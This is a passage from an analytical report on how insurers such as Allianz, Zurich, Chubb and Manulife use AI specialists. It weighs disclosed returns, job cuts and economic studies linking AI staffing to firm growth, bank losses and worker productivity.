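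### Allianz, Zurich, Chubb and USAA

Allianz has the largest AI workforce in the index and has also tried to train nearly all its other employees. Its AI Run, a 12-week programme on generative AI and how to write instructions for it, reached more than 150,000 people in 2025, according to Allianz's *AI at Work*. That is about 96% of its 156,000 employees, though some of those "reached" may not have finished the course. A separate programme has taught data skills to more than 35,000 people.

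Allianz has registered over 900 AI use cases, and its employees have built more than 30,000 AI agents on an internal platform for experiments. Most of those agents are presumably personal tools or trials. Either number could indicate how much AI Allianz has, but neither measures how much money that AI makes.

Nemo, its system for spoiled-food claims, is a better example of what the specialists build. Its agents check storm data, confirm that the policy covers the loss, look for fraud, pay claims and log each decision for regulators. Sellers described it as the most advanced use of AI agents found among the 30 insurers. Spoiled food is a sensible place to start because the claims are simple and mistakes cost little. But with so little money at stake in each claim, Nemo can't have much effect on the profits of a company this size.

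Allianz made an operating profit of €17.4 billion in 2025 and a record €14.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from €13.1 billion a year earlier. It has not said how much of this came from AI. A benefit the size of Generali's €100 million would be 0.6% of Allianz's annual operating profit, too small for outsiders to detect in its accounts.

Zurich made the biggest jump in the 2026 index, from 12th to fourth. It rose ten places to seventh on Talent, and its AI workforce grew 1.6 times as fast as the index average, according to Insurance Journal. If that average is the 32% for the whole group, its AI workforce grew by about 51%. People in AI development make up 44% of its AI staff. Zurich has also invested £1.3 million in UK AI apprenticeships and built ZurichIQ, a set of generative AI tools for claims, underwriting and legal work now used in several countries.

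This is good evidence that an insurer can climb the ranking quickly by hiring, but most of Zurich's new staff joined too recently for anyone to tell whether the company has earned anything from hiring them. Zurich also rose partly because it disclosed more use cases with outcomes, so some of its improvement may be in reporting.

Chubb rose from eighth to third on Talent after announcing in late 2025 that it planned to cut its total headcount by 20%. Its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, told shareholders that in some businesses technology and AI "will replace what humans do entirely", and that the change requires engineers to work closely with people who know the business.

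The cuts could raise Chubb's AI talent density even without new hires. If the company kept every specialist while cutting total staff by 20%, its density would increase by a quarter. Evident did not explain Chubb's rise, but the cuts probably account for little of it so far, since the new ranking came out only about half a year after the announcement. They could help the company in later editions.

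USAA ranks first for specialist capability but 27th for developing talent. Evident attributes USAA's capability to a supply of military veterans with technical and cybersecurity experience. A company that can recruit them may have less need to train its own specialists, so its low score for development could reflect a sensible choice. But its claims handlers and underwriters may not know how to use what the specialists build. USAA fell from third to eighth in the overall ranking while still leading on capability.

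### What AI projects achieve, according to insurers

Insurers publish results for single projects more often than for the whole company. Of Evident's 65 use cases with a stated outcome, about 49 (75%) showed productivity gains and one (2%) showed revenue growth. A company can measure faster work within weeks, but it may need years of claims to see whether underwriting has improved.

The published results are often several steps away from profit:

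- Intact's Underwriting Advisor, a generative AI tool for commercial insurance, increased quote processing by 24% and filled in 56% of the data fields automatically. More quotes help only if customers accept them and the prices are right.
- Manulife's automated underwriting system in Canada handles more than half of eligible applications for individual life insurance, some in as little as two minutes. This saves underwriters' time, but the company could lose much more than it saves if the system accepted too many people in poor health.
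- A Manulife sales tool for American retirement plans tripled the number of sales opportunities compared with 2024. An opportunity is not yet a sale.

Manulife expects only a fifth of its C$1 billion to come from efficiency, which seems to contradict the index, where three-quarters of the use cases show productivity gains. This is partly because Evident counts projects rather than their financial value. One good pricing model could be worth more than 49 tools that each save a few hours a week. Manulife may also not count absorbing growth as efficiency, although both come from getting more work out of the same staff.

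Revenue gains may be more common than Evident's 2% suggests. Hughes (2026), in *One in four insurers are scaling AI to reinvent their business*, reported on research involving the consulting firm Accenture. The research found "tangible revenue gains" from AI at insurers, along with a major gap between experiments and company-wide use. Companies may tell a consultant about gains they don't publish. But Accenture sells AI projects to insurers, so it has an interest in finding such gains.

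Evident classifies 49% of all disclosed use cases as narrow, meaning they aim to make work faster, cut costs or smooth processes. Only 8% are advanced enough to improve decisions across connected workflows. The advanced group could grow quickly. AI agents can carry out several steps on their own, and a quarter of the use cases disclosed in the six months before the 2026 index showed evidence of them, up from one in 20 in the previous six months.

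### Selective disclosure

The 65 use cases are a small sample, equal to only 7% of the 900 that Allianz alone has registered. They probably also make the results look better than they are, because companies have more reason to announce successful projects than abandoned ones. Five insurers account for nearly half of the well-documented use cases in the index, and half of the 20 insurers outside the top ten still publish no outcomes.

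The same problem affects company-wide returns. Suppose AI gains ten insurers 100 million each, costs another ten 100 million each and makes no difference to a further ten. The average effect is zero. If only three of the winners publish their results, the average published return is 100 million. All three figures are accurate, but a reader who took them as typical would greatly overestimate the average effect. Companies can also choose the definition and starting date that make their figure look best.

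Christian Preece, Evident's insurance director, takes a more positive view of disclosure. He told Balakrishnan that turning AI use into auditable numbers requires extra governance and monitoring, and called it "a real sign of maturity". Mousavizadeh likewise said that Manulife's published returns demonstrated "robust internal methodologies". This view has some merit, because a company that measures its projects can expand the good ones and stop the bad ones rather than risk paying for tools that nobody uses. Publishing a target also gives investors something to hold the company to.

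But Evident concludes more than the argument supports. Publishing a return is some evidence that an insurer can measure its AI, but weaker evidence that the AI is profitable, especially if the figure leaves out costs. Evident also has a financial interest in the question, since it sells companies comparisons of their AI spending and returns. Manulife, Intact and Generali could resolve much of the doubt by publishing costs alongside benefits and keeping the same definitions in a year when results are disappointing.

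An insurer that publishes no return may still have gained from AI. Preece suggested that Canadian companies may be culturally more willing to disclose. Consistent with this, two of the index's four Canadian insurers publish a return, compared with one of the other 26. Insurers without outside shareholders, such as USAA, have less reason to advertise their profits from AI, and others may not want to show competitors which projects work. Preece expected more insurers to publish returns in 2026 as investors ask about the cost of computing.

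### Job cuts and the evidence for them

By July 2026, insurers were increasingly linking job cuts to AI, and Snape (2026) asked in *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* whether the savings were producing the results insurers expected. Acrisure, an insurance broker, planned to cut 2,250 jobs, about 11% of its workforce, after cutting 400 accounting and back-office jobs the previous October. Allianz reportedly planned to cut up to 1,800 jobs in travel insurance, about 1% of its total staff. ERGO, part of Munich Re, planned to lose around 1,000 jobs by 2030.

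The research firm Gartner provides the main evidence that such cuts do not improve returns. Among organisations that had piloted or deployed autonomous business technology, about 80% had reduced their workforce. Those with strong returns from the technology had cut jobs at almost the same rate as those with modest or negative returns. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, accepted that job cuts can free up money but warned against relying on them alone.

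Snape's account of the finding covers how many organisations made cuts but not how deep the cuts were, which leaves some room for doubt. If the successful organisations typically cut 10% of their staff and the others 2%, 80% of each group could still have made cuts. Gartner's figures also describe organisations in general, and insurers may have more work that AI can take over because they handle a lot of routine paperwork.

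Peter McMurtrie, who advises insurers at the consulting firm West Monroe, said insurers have been automating repetitive work for more than a decade, and that AI speeds this up while shifting the remaining jobs toward complicated decisions and dealing with customers. He objected to describing this change simply as machines replacing workers. He expects transactional claims processing, customer service and underwriting support to change the most. His description of the work is reasonable, but an insurer can't use it to estimate how many people it will need.

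Chubb, Allianz and Munich Re are all in Evident's index, and their planned job cuts are public, but none of them is among the three insurers that have published a company-wide return. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the returns justify the cuts. The companies may have convincing results they haven't published, perhaps from trials in the departments where they plan to cut. They may also be betting on what AI will be able to do by the time the cuts take effect, which is defensible given how quickly the technology is improving.

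## Studies that try to separate cause from correlation

No economist appears to have tested whether hiring AI specialists makes an insurer more successful. The closest evidence comes from listed American companies in general. Those that built up AI staff in the 2010s later grew faster but did not become more efficient. At large American banks, more AI staff was associated with higher losses from fraud, legal trouble and system failures.

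### What a causal claim needs

To test whether AI specialists make insurers successful or successful insurers hire more AI specialists, researchers would ideally pick some insurers at random, make them hire AI specialists and compare them with the rest a few years later. Nobody can run that experiment, so economists try to imitate it with data on companies that chose for themselves whether to hire.

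These studies usually start by comparing changes over time. Suppose insurer A's premiums grew 8% a year before it hired any AI specialists and 9% a year afterwards. Insurer B hired none, and its growth rose from 4% to 5% over the same years. A now grows almost twice as fast as B, but both growth rates rose by one percentage point, so the hiring made no visible difference.

This comparison can still mislead if A had better prospects than B to begin with. Large companies and fast-growing ones may hire more AI staff and also have more growth ahead of them, so researchers compare companies of similar size and past growth. They can only match companies on traits they can measure, which leaves out others such as the quality of the chief executive.

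To separate cause from correlation, economists look for an instrument, which is something that led some companies to hire more AI specialists but was unrelated to their business prospects. For example, an insurer might find specialists easy to recruit because the university it had always hired from happened to be good at AI. If such insurers did better afterwards, the hiring would be a likely reason.

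### AI staff and company growth from 2010 to 2018

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to meeting all these requirements. It measures a company's investment in AI by the share of its employees who work on AI, the same idea as Evident's AI talent density.

They used about 180 million American job advertisements to work out which skills belong to AI work. For each of roughly 15,000 skills, they calculated:

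AI-relatedness = advertisements that require the skill and also ask for AI, machine learning, language processing or computer vision ÷ all advertisements that require the skill

TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, scored 0.9, while Microsoft Office scored 0.003. The researchers then searched a database of résumés, which covers about 64% of American workers, for 67 of the highest-scoring skills. They counted people as AI workers if one of these terms appeared in their job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from around that time.

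By this count, AI workers made up 0.29% of employees at listed American companies in 2018, up from 0.04% in 2007. Evident's figure for insurers in 2026 is nearly seven times as high. AI has spread a great deal since 2018, and Evident may also count more kinds of jobs.

The main sample was 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector. For each one, the researchers related the change in its AI share between 2010 and 2018 to its growth over the same years:

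change in log sales = β × change in AI share + controls + industry effect + error

The controls include the company's size, cash holdings and age in 2010, and the wages and education of workers in its area. β is the extra growth associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in AI share (standard deviation measures how widely companies differ). The table gives the results, including separate ones for small, medium and large companies.

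| Extra growth over eight years | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 19.5% | 18.1% | 22.3% |
| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.8% |
| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% |
| All companies, with the university instrument | 32% | 33% | 36% |

The sales result equals about 2% of extra growth a year. It held in finance, which includes insurance, and in manufacturing and retail.

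The timing suggests that growth did not simply lead to AI hiring. Companies that expanded their AI staff had not been growing faster than others in the years just before, but their sales pulled ahead two to three years afterwards. The result also held after adjusting for each company's growth between 2000 and 2008 and its investment in robots, ordinary IT and other kinds of data analysis.

Their instrument was the share of each company's science and engineering staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities with strong AI research. The researchers used it to predict how much each company's AI share would rise. Companies with a larger predicted rise grew faster, as the last row of the table shows.

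The argument also depends on timing. Businesses outside technology took little interest in AI until about 2012, so a retailer that recruited from one of these universities in 2010 was probably not looking for AI specialists. Companies with high scores had not grown unusually fast before 2010.

One objection is that graduates of these universities may also be good at other things. Babina and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for how much each company hired from the top ten universities and from those strong in computer science generally. But the graduates could still have brought other skills that became more valuable in the 2010s, and no test can fully rule this out.

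The instrumented estimates are also imprecise. The 32% estimate for sales has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 61%, so it supports the view that AI staff helped companies grow but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

This is fairly strong evidence of an effect at large companies. But Babina and colleagues warn that companies that hired AI staff probably had to spend money on other parts of product development as well. They therefore do not treat their results as the return on investment in AI, and an insurer that hires some data scientists but changes nothing else can't assume it will get 2% more growth a year.

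### Growth without lower costs

The companies' operating expenses rose by an extra 19.1%, almost as much as their sales (19.5%). Neither sales per worker nor total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both labour and capital, changed significantly.

An insurer that followed the same pattern would grow without improving its combined ratio. If the insurer in the earlier example, with premiums of 100 and costs of 93, saw both grow by 19%, its underwriting profit would rise from 7 to 8.3, but its combined ratio would still be 93%. The study therefore doesn't support Evident's claim that AI lowered insurers' expense ratios, at least for the AI of the 2010s.

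The growth seems to have come from new products. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI share was associated with about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents, but no increase in process patents, which cover ways of making or doing things. Babina and colleagues suggest that AI makes product development cheaper because companies can use data to learn faster what works and what customers want.

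Sales growth is a less reliable sign of success in insurance than in most industries. A manufacturer usually knows what a product cost to make when it sells it, but an insurer doesn't know what a policy will cost until the claims arrive. An insurer that charges too little can attract customers quickly and lose money on them for years. A study of insurers would need to include combined ratios for several years after the hiring, as well as premiums.

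Small companies gained nothing measurable from AI staff. Babina and colleagues think this is because large companies collect more data, which AI systems need. This would matter a lot to a regional insurer, but all 30 companies in Evident's index are large. Size may also matter less than it did. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) tracked when companies installed AI products and found that they patented more afterwards. The effect was not concentrated among larger firms. Buying a finished product may need less data than building one, which could explain the difference.

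### Productivity in later studies

In the 2010s, before generative AI, a typical AI system could predict which loans would default or recognise objects in a photograph, but it could not read a claims file and draft a reply. Some newer studies do find productivity gains.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the US. It estimates that AI raises European firms' labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs. It uses the rate at which similar American firms adopted AI as an instrument for European firms' adoption. Good management at a Spanish furniture maker can't affect how many American furniture makers use AI. However, a worldwide boom in furniture could affect both the Spanish firm's productivity and American AI adoption, so the instrument is not perfect.

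The 4% gain came from capital deepening (more equipment and other capital per worker) and went mostly to medium-sized and large firms. The sample excludes financial firms, including insurers.

Babina's view has also changed since her 2024 result. In *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, she describes productivity gains that build up over several years. They are largest for AI jobs that create "organization capital", lasting knowledge held in a company's systems, data and ways of working. At an insurer, this might be a pricing model built on its own claims history. An assistant that helps staff write emails faster would contribute much less.

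This is a good argument for hiring specialists instead of only buying software, since a rival can buy the same assistant but not the same claims history. It also suggests that the number of specialists is a poor guide to returns, because two insurers could each employ 500, one to build pricing models and the other to connect purchased chatbots to old databases.

The 2024 study can't show whether companies do better by developing AI or by buying it, because it doesn't separate the two groups, according to a table of earlier research in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026). The same table includes a French study in which AI made companies' productivity growth more erratic, mainly among those that bought it. The French study covers only predictive AI, so its findings may not apply to current tools.

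The results for profits are harder to interpret than those for productivity. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large American companies from 1 to 5 on how far they have adopted AI. Outside the technology sector, companies at an early stage of adoption had net profit margins 2 to 3 percentage points lower than companies with little or no AI, while those at the most advanced stage had margins 12.6 points higher.

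The early dip makes sense because most companies deduct AI spending from profit immediately instead of spreading it over several years. But 12.6 points is more than many companies' entire profit margin, and AI is unlikely to have produced all of it. The paper notes that companies may adopt AI more aggressively when they expect to benefit most. Companies that were already strong may also be more likely to adopt it. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms that adopt AI are larger and more productive than others.

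### More jobs, mostly for senior staff

In September 2026, newspapers and trade sites reported that companies using AI were adding more jobs than those that weren't. The reports were based on a study by Bharat Chandar of Stanford University and Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, who analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. *AI Adoption Is Driving Hiring, but Mostly for Senior Roles* (Kishan, 2026) reports that senior employment rose by 6.7% over five years at companies that adopted AI, while junior employment fell by 3%. If three in ten employees were junior, total staff would have grown by nearly 4%.

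These figures don't fully support the headline. A company that is already expanding has more money to spend on new tools and more reason to try them, so the growth may have come first. The data also start in January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The split between senior and junior jobs is harder to explain by earlier growth, because an expanding company would normally hire at both levels.

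Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found a similar split using a measure closer to the hiring of AI specialists. They looked for companies that had advertised for an "AI integrator", someone to bring generative AI into the business. According to AI World's summary of the study, which covered 285,000 firms, junior hiring at these companies slowed sharply from the start of 2023 while senior employment kept growing.

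Job growth at companies that use AI may not last. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares companies by their exposure to AI agents. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 3% less growth in job postings over the following nine months, after adjusting for industry and company characteristics. This study is more recent than the September one, but it measures exposure to agents, which a company can have without using them.

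Insurers look different from the average AI adopter. At the 30 insurers in Evident's index, total staff fell while the number of AI specialists rose. AI may still have helped these companies, since an insurer that handles the same business with fewer people has lower expenses. Employment growth, which most of these studies count as a good result, is therefore a poor measure of success in an industry that is trying to cut staff.

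### Higher losses at banks

Banks resemble insurers more than retailers or manufacturers do, because they are heavily regulated, handle money for millions of customers and decide which risks to accept. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) applied Babina and colleagues' measure of AI staff and their university instrument to 2010–2018 data on 36 large American banking groups.

The study covered operational losses, which are losses from causes such as fraud, mistakes, lawsuits and broken computer systems. Large banks have to report these losses to the Federal Reserve in detail, including many that never become public, and the study used records of 259,408 losses.

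Banks with one standard deviation more AI staff had 24% higher operational losses relative to their assets. For the median bank in the sample, with $174 billion in assets, the difference was about $12 million a quarter. The link also appeared in comparisons of each bank with itself over time and in an instrumental-variable analysis.

If the median bank earned 1% on its assets, its annual profit would be about $1.7 billion, and the extra losses would take a little under 3% of it. AI could easily have brought in more than that through higher sales. However, very large losses also became more frequent, and these can threaten a bank even when the average loss is small.

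Having more AI staff was linked to higher losses from outside fraud, the treatment of clients and system failures, but not to losses from employee fraud, workplace disputes or damage to buildings. A badly run bank would probably have had more employee fraud too, so this pattern suggests that the cause was AI or the digital systems around it. But McLemore and Mihov also expected AI to affect processing errors, and found no link there.

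A bank with better detection software may also notice fraud that other banks miss, which would raise its recorded losses even if its true losses were no higher. Better detection couldn't explain the system failures, which are hard to overlook at any bank.

The damage was worse at banks with weak risk management. An insurer could face similar problems if, for example, its pricing model violated discrimination law or its automated claims system paid thousands of false claims before anyone noticed. Whether a large AI team is a sign of higher profit or future trouble at an insurer might therefore depend on how well it manages risk.

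In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) used data on 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025. Banks that adopted generative AI performed better than others, but this correlation was misleading. Kikuchi then compared the adopters with a group of non-adopters, weighted so that its earlier performance followed the same path as theirs. By this comparison, adoption made the banks' performance worse after the release of ChatGPT, an effect he calls an "Implementation Tax".

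In other words, banks that were already doing well adopted AI, and it hurt their performance at first. The same could be true of insurers near the top of Evident's ranking. The finding about banks is uncertain, because American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 and hurt some banks much more than others. If adopters held more long-term bonds, they would have done worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

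Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking*, also found lower profitability at banks that used more AI, along with more volatile earnings. Their index of AI use includes cloud computing and big data, so some of the effect may come from large computer projects in general. Among companies in general, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile*, found that AI reduced volatility.

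The findings on credit risk, which is closer to an insurer's main business, are more favorable. McLemore and Mihov cite research by Ebrahimitorki and Kim (2025) in which banks that adopted AI had fewer bad loans. Deciding whom to lend to is similar to deciding whom to insure, so AI may help banks and insurers choose customers even while it makes their operations more fragile.

### An AI assistant for customer-support staff

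Studies of individual workers can get closer to a proper experiment, because a company can give a tool to some employees before others. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. It compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, which removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone at once, such as a busy season.

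With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found signs that the assistant helped agents learn and that it improved their English.

Insurers do much similar work, so a gain of this kind is plausible in their call centres. Its effect on profit would be modest. An agent who solves 15% more problems per hour needs 13% fewer hours for the same work. If call-centre wages make up 3 of the 28 in expenses in the earlier example, the insurer's combined ratio improves by about 0.4 points before it pays for the tool. The insurer saves nothing if the agents keep the same hours and no extra customers call.

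The study measured the effect of using an AI assistant, not of hiring AI specialists. An insurer could buy such an assistant from a supplier and need only a few people to install it. The 15% result is therefore evidence that AI can make insurance work more productive, but not that an insurer with 1,000 specialists would gain more than one with 100.

The assistant helped beginners most, which is compatible with the fall in junior employment at companies that adopt AI. When each beginner is more productive, a company needs fewer of them to handle the same number of calls. Some tools may also take over the simplest questions, which beginners used to learn on.

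### What carries over to insurers

The result most applicable to insurers is that large companies grew faster after building up their AI staff. The insurers in Evident's index are large, many have listed shares, and the finding held in the finance sector. Sales took two to three years to respond, so if the result applies to these insurers, investors would see the effect of specialists hired in the year to June 2026 in premiums around 2028 or 2029.

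The size of the effect probably does not carry over to large insurers today. Babina and colleagues studied a period when most companies had almost no AI staff, and the typical company in their sample added none. A company's first few data scientists may be worth much more than the next hundred, and large insurers are now well past their first few. But today's specialists work with much more capable systems, which could make each of them more valuable than a specialist in the 2010s. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

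Insurers also use AI for different purposes. The growth in the 2010s came from new products, while three-quarters of the results that insurers disclose publicly are productivity gains. Babina and colleagues looked for such gains and did not find them. The later European study and the customer-support study give more reason to expect them now, though neither measured the effect of AI specialists.

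The evidence from banks covers only American companies and mostly predates generative AI. It is still the closest match to insurance by type of business, and it gives insurers a reason to track errors, complaints and fraud alongside their savings.

A researcher could study insurers directly by matching résumé data to the combined ratios of several hundred American companies and comparing each one before and after it expanded its AI staff. The ratios could come from the detailed accounts that American insurers file with state regulators, whether or not they have listed shares. The university instrument might also work for insurers.
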